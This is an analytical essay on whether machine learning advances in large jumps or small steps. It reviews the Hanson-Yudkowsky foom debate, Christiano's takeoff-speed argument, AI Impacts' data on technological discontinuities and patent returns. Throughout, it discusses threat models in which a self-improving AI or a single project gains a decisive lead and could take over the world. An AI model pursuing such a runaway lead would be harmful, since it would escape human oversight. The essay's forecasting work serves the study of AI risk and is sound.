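# Does machine learning advance in large jumps or small steps? The evidence from papers, benchmarks and unpublished work

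## What lumpy progress means and why it is disputed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve at a task by learning from data. People who study its progress disagree about whether most of the gain comes from a few very large advances or from many small ones. The degree to which a few large advances account for total progress is usually called "lumpiness". Bergal (2019) described the same contrast as a few big improvements against a slow and steady trickle.

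### How the dispute began

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, shared a blog called Overcoming Bias, where they argued about whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself, uses the improvement to improve itself further, and gets far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this might take a week, but added that his argument would still hold if it took two years.

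In November 2008 Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not appear within a century. They differed most on the chance that a single AI, written directly by programmers, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. In 2011 they held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. In his summary of the debate, Hanson reduced their disagreement to how "chunky", or lumpy, the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are.

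Hanson returned to the question in March 2018 on Overcoming Bias. By then Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go without human examples, as evidence for his side. Hanson wrote that the main reason he could see to expect one team to pull ahead was that AI progress might be unusually lumpy, so that finding a big lump could put a team far in front. He proposed using published results to test this, since a field with unusually large lumps should also have unusually unequal citations.

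Whether progress is lumpy affects how well some safety measures would work and how much warning people would get. A design that keeps a single system's values from drifting might protect everybody if one team can leap far ahead, but it protects much less if many systems of similar ability exist side by side. Hanson argued that preventing drift across all of them would take strong global governance. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), he argued for postponing most work on AI risk, because detailed knowledge of actual systems has usually been the key to controlling them, and because money invested now will pay for more analysis later. That argument depends on there being a period when troublesome systems exist but are still weak enough to study. Hanson accepts this, and in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias) he called the foom scenario the main reason for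 society to worry about AI risk now.

### Measuring concentration

Two hypothetical research fields each have ten advances whose sizes add up to 10. In the even field, every advance has size 1. In the lumpy field, one advance has size 9 and the other nine have size 1/9 each.

The *effective number of advances* is the square of the summed sizes divided by the sum of the squared sizes:

N = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

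This measure gives the number of equal advances that would be as concentrated as the real ones. For the even field it is 100/10, or 10. For the lumpy field it is 100/(81 + 1/9), or about 1.2, which means the field progressed much as if it had made a single discovery.

The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes, runs from 0, when all items are equal, to nearly 1, when one item has almost everything. It is the average difference between two items drawn at random, divided by twice the mean. The even field scores 0 and the lumpy field 0.8. The two measures can diverge, and they do in data like citation counts. If the even field gains ninety papers that contributed nothing, its Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.9, while the effective number stays at 10. A high Gini coefficient may therefore reflect a long tail of papers that contributed nothing rather than a few dominant ones.

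Citation counts often resemble a *lognormal distribution*, a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The width of that bell curve, called sigma, determines the inequality regardless of the average, so a field with long reference lists can be compared with a field with short ones. With a sigma of 1, the top tenth of papers hold about 39% of all citations and the Gini coefficient is 0.52. With a sigma of 2, these figures rise to about 76% and 0.84. In a large sample, the effective number of papers falls from about 37% of the actual number at a sigma of 1 to about 2% at a sigma of 2.

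Unlike these measures, a *discontinuity* depends on when advances happen. It is a jump in a measured performance trend far above what extrapolation predicted, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once. If each field makes one advance a year and the lumpy field's big advance comes last, performance there rises by 1/9 a year until an advance of 9 delivers 81 years of progress at once. Each advance in the even field delivers one year of progress. If the lumpy field's big advance came first, there would be no earlier trend to compare it with, but the field's Gini coefficient and effective number would be the same.

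This arithmetic depends on what an observer counts as one advance. Suppose a historian decides that the advance of size 9 was really nine separate ideas of size 1. The effective number rises from 1.2 to 11 and the Gini coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the events are the same. A comparison between fields avoids this problem only if it uses the same unit for both, such as the published paper.

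There is also no agreed threshold above which progress counts as lumpy. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* asks whether a normal distribution would qualify or only one with a thick tail. Hanson denies that machine learning is much lumpier than other research, but the entry asks whether a runaway project might need only the typical amount of lumpiness. This is a fair objection. Hanson would be right if machine learning were exactly as lumpy as chemistry, but its largest advances could still be large enough to matter.

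### Lumps and warning time

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with the forecasting group AI Impacts, Hanson explained how lumpiness affects warning. If a goal is 200 years away on average and would be achieved by a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance that it comes next year is 1 in 200. Hanson granted that this is high enough to justify doing something now. If the goal requires many small steps, he said, it will take about as long as expected, perhaps 10% more or less.

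A short calculation shows where a figure like 10% comes from. Suppose the goal needs n equal steps, one after another, and each step arrives at random, so that its chance of arriving next month is the same however long researchers have already waited. Call the average wait for one step m. The average wait for the whole goal is n × m. Slow steps and quick steps partly cancel, so the standard deviation, the typical gap between the actual date and the average one, grows only to √n × m. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

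(√n × m) / (n × m) = 1/√n

The standard deviation of the arrival time is 100% of the average wait for a goal that takes one step, 32% for ten steps, and 10% for a hundred. With Hanson's average of two centuries, the hundred-step goal typically arrives within about 20 years of its expected date. It has about a 0.3% chance of arriving in the first 150 years, compared with 53% for the one-step goal. The standard deviation is the same share of the wait whatever the average is. With an average of ten years, a one-step goal has nearly a 10% chance of arriving in the first year, and a hundred-step goal typically arrives within a year of its expected date.

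Real steps differ in size. If the average wait for each step is proportional to its size, the effective number of advances replaces n in the formula. Both fields above have ten advances to make, but the even field has a spread of 32% and the lumpy one has a spread of 90%, close to that of a goal with one step.

Small steps give warning only to people who know how many remain. As Hanson himself pointed out, the finish date is still close to random for anyone who has no idea how much work is left. Someone who knows that the field is halfway through the hundred steps can expect another century of work, give or take 14 years, and can almost rule out finishing in the next five years. In the one-step case, the chance of finishing in those five years is about 2.5%, however long people have already waited. Hanson was confident in 2019 that AI was not nearly finished, but he relied on the opinions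 of experienced researchers, which are much weaker evidence than a count of steps would be.

The formula also assumes that the waits are independent. A funding collapse or a sudden abundance of computing power would slow or speed up all hundred steps together, so the errors would no longer cancel and the true spread would exceed 10%. Yudkowsky raised a broader objection in *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008. He wrote that no mathematics would quantitatively predict the course of a self-improving AI, because real life would include discrete jumps, bottlenecks and insights. This is a reasonable objection to using the formula to forecast a date. It is a weaker objection to the comparison, because a low effective number represents jumps and bottlenecks.

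### Insights, performance and leads

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the size of researchers' insights, the size of the jumps in what their systems can do, and the size of one team's lead over the others. Any one of these can be large while the other two are small.

Large insights can produce smooth gains in performance. Hanson told AI Impacts that big ideas usually need many small complementary insights before they work. A new training method may therefore start out worse than the refined old one and overtake it only after years of small improvements, with no visible jump in the performance record.

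Small insights can also produce a jump. A commenter on Hanson's 2018 Overcoming Bias post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, for which engineers made many small improvements that each left the explosive yield at zero. Once all of them were in place, the yield rose to the equivalent of 22 kilotons of TNT.

Yudkowsky's case did not always require a single grand insight. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he described human brains as effectively discontinuous with chimpanzee brains and attributed the difference to "a whole bag of design improvements". This claim is about a jump in performance, so evidence that insights are small would not refute it.

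Lumpiness is only one of the factors that determine how far a leader gets ahead. In 2008 Hanson listed the conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest. One was lumpy design, because a product's quality varies more between firms when it depends on a few crucial choices. The others included how unequal the competitors' resources are, whether earlier wins help a firm win again, and how quickly information leaks. Yudkowsky agreed on these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. With enough recursivity, a modest insight could compound into a long lead.

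Two examples from the Jane Street debate show that the size of a jump in progress can differ greatly from the size of one firm's lead. Both concern emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. Hanson supposed that emulations ran twenty times faster than people but that every firm's emulations were equally cost-effective. The whole economy would then grow faster, but no firm would gain on its rivals. By contrast, Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 exchange, in which a firm whose emulations ran just 10% faster might win every customer. Hanson replied that being 10% better at one thing, or even twice as good, is rarely a big advantage, because competitors differ in so many respects. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, saying that they are inefficient. He had just mentioned a study in which productivity varied fivefold between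 factories and the least productive still took ten years to go out of business.

In AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace wrote that some group could take over the world without a step change in anything, but this seemed to her less likely than a takeover with one. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson wrote that three things are each rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader of that essay objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would also advance fast. If the reader is right, multiplying the three small probabilities would understate the danger.

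Self-improvement also makes the size of a lump hard to define. Another commenter on the 2018 post expected some small lump to snowball into the largest lump ever. The reply was that an advance which allows more self-improvement is, for that reason, a larger lump. Both remarks can be true, because the first measures an advance on the day it appears and the second includes everything that follows from it. Citations build up for years as later researchers use an idea, so they are closer to the second measure. Scores on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, measure only the first. Neither citations nor benchmark scores measure how far the leading team is ahead of the next one.

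## The case for many small advances

Robin Hanson bases his case for small steps on the history of innovation in general. In a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that, according to a vast literature, most of the value in research and innovation usually comes from many small advances, and that computer science and AI had so far followed the same pattern. He named two exceptions, nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. On this view, people who expect AI to be another exception need a reason specific to AI.

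### Why most steps might be small

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson recalled a chart of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. He said the line was not exactly smooth, but its biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total movement. He thought most technology looks like this because a big idea needs complementary insights, which arrive gradually.

Hanson also gave a reason to expect small steps towards machine intelligence. He said that most of the value in what people learn at school, what workers learn on the job and what companies know comes from many specific tools, and little from the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small because most tools contribute little. Suppose the most valuable of a thousand tools accounts for 5% of what a system can do. Doubling that tool's usefulness makes the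 whole system only 5% better. Hanson believes that human brains are smart in the same way, because they contain many powerful modules, none of which is fully general.

Hanson considered the objection that AI researchers may have found only small lumps because they have not yet reached the "mother lode", the few large ideas at the core of intelligence. He replied that this requires intelligence to be simple underneath. Something with ten parts can be simple, with each part a big discovery, but something with 100,000 parts cannot. He suspected that people believe in the simple version because they associate intelligence with mathematics and with geniuses like John von Neumann, whose work seems to consist of a few elegant ideas. He said the data on competing organisms, firms and nations show lots of little things instead.

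This is an argument from analogy, and Hanson described evidence that would change his mind. When he worked as an AI researcher, he noticed that papers presented each system as a new architecture, but the good systems seemed to be good mainly because of the work put into them. He suggested that developers vary architecture and effort separately and measure how much each contributes. A better architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but hardly changes when powerful AI arrives, whereas whoever finds one that improves it a hundredfold could suddenly be a hundred times better than everyone else.

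### What a single large result shows

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for large jumps. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that one big gain in AI research, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed. He added that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose that a field of ordinary lumpiness produces a result as large as AlphaGo Zero in 10% of years, and an unusually lumpy field does so in 30%. In any single year, such a result is three times as likely in the lumpy field. But people picked out the year of AlphaGo Zero because of the result, so a fair comparison has to include the years around it. A decade has a 39% chance of containing exactly one such result in the ordinary field and a 12% chance in the lumpy one, so seeing exactly one favours the ordinary field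 by about three to one. Two results would favour neither field by much, and three would favour the lumpy field by almost five to one.

The comparison with earthquakes is imperfect because seismologists have long catalogues, so one more earthquake changes their estimates little, whereas modern machine learning has a short history in which each large result is a bigger share of the evidence. The comparison also assumes that the result lies within the ordinary range. A gain far larger than an ordinary field would ever produce would be strong evidence by itself. Hanson granted to AI Impacts that AlphaGo looked like a lump, but thought it was in keeping with the previous 70 years of computing. He also recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo's strength ahead of the trend over time, but on trend for the computing power it used.

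### Slightly worse versions

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has since replaced Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest influence to abilities far beyond those of people. His argument does not require intelligence to have thousands of parts.

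He argues that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. The world would therefore be changing very fast before the most powerful AI existed.

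Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so the economy would pass through an intermediate stage on its way to explosive growth. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In their online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed mainly about the second step. Yudkowsky accepted that some precursor always exists, but denied that an AI with 19 of the 20 crucial insights must have 95% of the final system's ability, or even 10% of its effect on the world. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but that these did not fly 80% slower. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's market value.

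Chimpanzees are the hardest case for Christiano's view, since their brains resemble human brains but they have not built even a small fraction of a civilisation. He answered that evolution never optimised chimpanzees for usefulness. He argued that a process makes smooth progress on whatever it optimises, while everything else can change abruptly. Developers will optimise AI for usefulness, so in his view its usefulness should grow smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection still got from an ape to a human by adding a fairly small number of genes. He concluded that some small changes bring many new abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one too.

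Christiano's second step is the weaker of the two. It fails wherever a technology has to pass a threshold before it is useful, and Yudkowsky gave several examples. Christiano's point about optimisation is stronger because it implies that, for technologies in general, measures people care about should jump less often than measures they hardly try to improve. AI Impacts' data on past technologies fit this prediction.

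### The value of patents and inventions

Hanson's claim that most value lies in small innovations can also be tested against data on financial returns. In a note he added to his Overcoming Bias post, he suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant than citations. Economists have found that the returns to invention are much more concentrated than his summary of the literature implies. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight datasets and found that the most successful 10% of each sample captured between 48% and 93% of its total returns. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors and described the private returns to innovation as extremely skewed.

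If returns in Scherer and Harhoff's samples are roughly lognormal, sigma ranges from about 1.2 to 2.8 across the samples. At the lower end, the bottom 90% of inventions earn just over half of the money, and Hanson is about right. At the upper end, the bottom 90% earn only 7%, and the top 1% earn about two thirds.

These figures contradict Hanson less than they seem to, because profit is a poor measure of the size of an advance. A modest improvement to a product with a huge market can earn more than a major one in a small market. Samples of patents and commercial inventions also leave out the many minor improvements that nobody patents, which make up much of what Hanson means by small innovations.

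Many small gains can produce large rewards. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, related profits from inventions and high-technology start-ups to Gibrat's law, under which a quantity grows by a random percentage at each stage. These percentages compound, so after enough stages the outcomes approach a lognormal distribution. A few projects earn very large returns even though no single stage contributed much.

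The patent literature further weakens Hanson's argument that many small steps make the date of human-level AI fairly predictable. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that returns to innovation are too skewed for good and bad outcomes to average out well. Even an investor with many projects remains substantially uncertain about the total return, because so much depends on a few big successes. If advances in AI are as unequal as the returns in the more skewed of these samples, thousands of them will not make progress predictable.

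### A search for jumps in past technologies

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues looked for sudden jumps in records of technological performance. They collected about ninety suggestions for cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They eventually examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators.

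For each trend, the researchers recorded the best performance they could confirm at each date. They judged whether progress so far looked like a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant period. For a straight line, the size of a discontinuity is then:

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

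In the worked example from AI Impacts, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity "substantial" if it was at least 10 years and "large" if it was at least 100. It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. The subtraction at the end of the formula makes the measure conservative. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress overnight, its discontinuity is zero.

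The team found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. These 14 came from ten events, since one event can produce a jump in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
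| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
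| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Large robust jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in the average trend. About two thirds of the trends had no such jumps, and in the rest they accounted for 38% of progress on average. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had no substantial discontinuity.

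AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump, because the team went looking for jumps. People were unlikely to suggest a technology with a steady history or receive a bounty for one. Among trends chosen at random, the share with a large robust jump would probably be below the 32% the team found. The bound is loose because the team studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

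The 14% excludes every jump of less than a century, along with the 25 large jumps that the team did not call robust because the trends were too unclear, so the other 86% of progress did not necessarily come from small steps. Some of those 25 jumps may be errors in sparse data, but others may be real.

The result also depends on the curve a researcher extrapolates. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Grace reported that all ten trends whose shape varied between linear and exponential had discontinuities, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have them. Some of the 88 jumps may therefore reflect the difficulty of choosing a curve.

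Several of the ten robust jumps also fit Hanson's account better than they appear to from the numbers alone. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times faster than the fastest ocean liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, which matched the record average speed of a liner in 1909. Aircraft kept getting faster for years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly far enough to cross. This threshold effect meant that many small improvements in speed entered the record as one large jump when aircraft range reached about 1,600 miles.

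The investigation also bears on Christiano's claim about optimisation. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance closer to its purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six performance measures averaged 0.3 each and had no large ones. The Paris Gun's shells, for example, reached about 25 miles when the earlier record was about one mile, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy and a small payload. Perhaps nobody had built such a gun before because it was hardly worth building. Six measures are too few to prove Christiano right, but the difference is in the direction he predicted.

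Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had believed, though "still not that common". She also found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest working temperature of superconductors rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace cautioned that this pattern was a quick observation. If it holds up, a jump is more important as a sign of faster progress to come than for the progress it delivers.

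### An estimate from fifty technologies

Because AI Impacts chose its trends for their jumps, its results cannot show how often an ordinary technology jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this from a less selective list. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology and judged each one, mostly from its Wikipedia entry. He thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list).

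Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust ones. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. Excluding printing, the technologies that did jump took an average of 88 years to make their first big jump, counted from 1750 or from the technology's start, whichever was later. From this he estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. For AI he raised the first estimate from 10% to 30% and the second from 1% to 2% a year, but admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment.

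The estimate depends heavily on one person's judgment, and Sempere warned that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. A researcher from the AI Impacts project compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had judged that seven of these had made big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven, or 43%. Using that figure instead of a third would raise his 8% to about 10%. The same researcher noted that broad entries such as robotics contain many technologies, and a jump in any of them makes the whole entry count as discontinuous, so the rate for a single technology would be much lower.

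Another critic thought the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and enough measures, almost anything looks continuous on some graph. A few specialists may watch a number rise steadily while everyone else experiences a shock. Sempere replied that he had not classified technologies this way. He counted radar as a discontinuity, for example, because it improved so quickly during the Second World War, even though it went through several versions. The critic is right that a smooth graph need not give outsiders any warning. Sempere's and AI Impacts' numbers therefore offer limited reassurance, but this doesn't weaken them as estimates of how often performance jumps.

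### From small steps to distant AI

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that, because most advances are small, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several centuries, and was unlikely to arrive much sooner without warning. He based the figure of a century on a calculation he had published in 2012, which used experienced researchers' estimates of how far their own areas had come and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. He trusted this more than the 40 or 50 years that researchers gave when asked directly. He pointed out that in one survey they gave dates about twice as distant when asked when most people would lose their jobs.

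Small steps support only part of this conclusion. They narrow the range of likely dates around the average, but the average depends on the rate of progress. A goal that is a century away at today's rate would be 20 years away if the rate rose fivefold, even if no single advance were large. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* similarly considers the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Even with no discontinuity, it gives a probability of about 15% that this takes less than a year and about 60% that it takes less than five years. Hanson accepted that past experience stops being relevant if the "regime" changes, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field. His estimate of a century therefore depends on the regime staying the same as well as on steps being small.

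By October 2026, events had weakened this inference without refuting it. As Hanson expected, AI has not replaced most human workers, but people who forecast human-level AI for 2040 expected the same, so this is little evidence that it will take a century. His assumption of a steady regime looks worse. In 2019 he compared the boom at that time with those of the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1990s, when demonstrations also impressed people. General-purpose language models have since gone well beyond demonstrations, and people use them every day to write software and do many other jobs that once needed separate programs.

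The breadth of these models also bears on Hanson's argument about tools. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky observed that developers were trying to make systems such as the language model GPT-3 more general and had achieved a shallow kind of generality. A network that handles many subjects may still consist of thousands of narrow skills, each learned from different parts of its training data, even though it looks quite unlike a collection of specialised tools. In that case, Hanson could be right that intelligence has many small parts even if a century turns out to be far too long an estimate.

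## The case for rare, large advances

People expect large jumps in AI for at least three reasons, and refuting one would not refute the others. Yudkowsky and some others think that a few deep insights account for most progress. A second argument is that performance will jump once the last necessary insight is in place, even if every insight is small. A third is that an advance that speeds up research will lead to many more advances.

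### A few deep insights

Early versions of AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned partly from games between human experts. They used two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. One network suggested good moves, the other judged positions, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used a single network, had no hand-written features of the game, and learned only by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) noted that the new program ran on four of Google's specialised chips, was superhuman after three days of self-play and was the strongest AlphaGo yet.

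For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, including the joseki, the standard sequences that players study, and the program played better without it. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that the need for this kind of knowledge, and for specialised components from many companies, would stop any one system from improving fast in many fields at once. AlphaGo Zero needed neither the human knowledge nor the components. In about two years, computer Go had also gone from programs that could not come close to beating a professional to one that played far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, because progress had been more extreme than his own side of the debate had expected.

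One detail in his account weakens the case for large advances. He thought that if other firms could not copy AlphaGo Zero, they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, such as the published network design ResNet. Part of the program's strength therefore came from earlier advances rather than the new insight.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero added one more simple, general tool to the many that computer science already has. Such tools sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, but nobody has come close to building a general intelligence out of them. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He granted that if a few simple tools were ever enough for most jobs in the economy, the team that found the last one might get far ahead of everyone else.

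The method also suits few problems outside games, because it needs a complete description of the current position and a short list of possible moves. A company deciding what to sell next year, for example, has neither.

Hanson's other objection was that a single large result is weak evidence of how often such results occur. One reader answered that AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth data point, because the same techniques had already transformed image recognition and Atari game playing. Whether this helps Yudkowsky depends on what counts as one advance. These results could be counted as several big gains within a few years, or as a single very large advance, because they all came from deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

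In their 2021 exchanges, Yudkowsky repeatedly told Christiano that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who held the gradual view. He also asked what it would mean for Christiano's view if EfficientZero, a program that learned video games from relatively few frames of play, turned out to be three, five or ten times as efficient as the best earlier program. Another participant thought EfficientZero's central trick was obvious, recalled people discussing it around 2018, and could not understand why DeepMind had not tried it.

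A large gain from an obvious idea is evidence against the view that competition uses up big opportunities early. Christiano could answer that learning Atari games from few frames was worth little money, so few people were trying hard to improve it. This answer is reasonable, but it means that jumps on benchmarks few people work on cannot settle the disagreement.

### A successor to language models

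The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never reach superintelligence, but that a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, will. He takes the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units built on a roughly uniform plan, as proof that such an algorithm exists. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet the same brain design let people invent farming, science and rockets.

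Byrnes expects that once the new approach does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, which puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He thinks crossing the gap will take two years at most, and that a single training run might do it within a week. He also thinks a human-level system might need only one gaming graphics card for training. He guesses that the new approach is 5 to 25 years away.

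Byrnes expects the final stage to take so little work because much of the work will already have been done. Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. Few people would notice it for most of that process, and whatever brought it to human level should take it further. This argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

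He concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, although he cites wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions.

The best reply appears in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. The commenter accepted that language models might not reach superintelligence, but expected any successor to appear first in a weaker and much less efficient form. They predicted that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a far larger cluster of chips would train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The commenter also argued that a simple algorithm can take a long time to develop, since a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research.

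That last remark partly supports Yudkowsky's side of his older dispute with Hanson. In 2017 a reader sympathetic to Hanson said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if AI systems became more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Language models partly meet this test, and Yudkowsky has since said that he was surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems needed. But language models took years to improve, so they are better evidence that the core of intelligence is simple than that it will arrive suddenly.

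The commenter also examined the comparison with Go. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40, with less than three times as much computation. However, the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer, and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

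If the available computation grew fivefold a year, a 30-fold increase would take about two years and a 300-fold increase about three and a half. But a developer whose system ran on one graphics card could rent 300 of them the next day. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the first impressive version will run on a few chips or already need a data centre.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a successor to language models would probably start where they stop improving and continue at the same rate. It bases its guess about the timing on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old, so the rule puts the chance of no equally important discovery in the next t years at 9/(9 + t). That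 leaves a one-in-four chance of one within three years.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt its own prediction of a smooth handover. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They could apply a modern data centre's worth of computation to a new method almost at once, so its progress might look much less gradual than that of language models.

### Thresholds

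The wiki entry *Lumpiness* describes two ways that many small insights could improve an AI. Each insight might make the AI slightly better, or most might have little effect until one acts like a missing gear and the AI suddenly becomes much better. Hanson seems to have the first possibility in mind, but the second would produce a discontinuity without any large insight.

The atomic bomb shows how this can happen. When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial split leads to this many in total:

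1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The energy released is negligible in all three cases. But if k is 2, the number of splits doubles in every generation, and about 80 doublings are enough for an explosion of 22 kilotons. Purer material, a denser core and a shell that reflects neutrons back all raise k. The improvement that takes k far enough past 1 may be no larger than the others, but there is no nuclear explosion without it.

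AI Impacts recorded a 7,000-year jump in explosive energy per unit of weight with the atomic bomb. The project found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak.

Equal insights therefore don't rule out a large jump in performance. If an AI design needs a hundred equal insights and is useless until it has all of them, the entire gain in performance comes with the last one. Yet its effective number of advances is 100 and its Gini coefficient is 0, the most even result possible. Somebody who knew how many insights remained could still predict the date of the jump fairly well. But nobody could infer that number from performance, which would be the same after ten insights as after ninety.

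Specialists may be able to track a better indicator, such as the total in the formula above, which rises smoothly and ever more steeply as k approaches 1. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used neutron counts this way to judge how close the first nuclear reactor was to sustaining its reaction. Nobody has a comparable measure for the missing pieces of a general intelligence.

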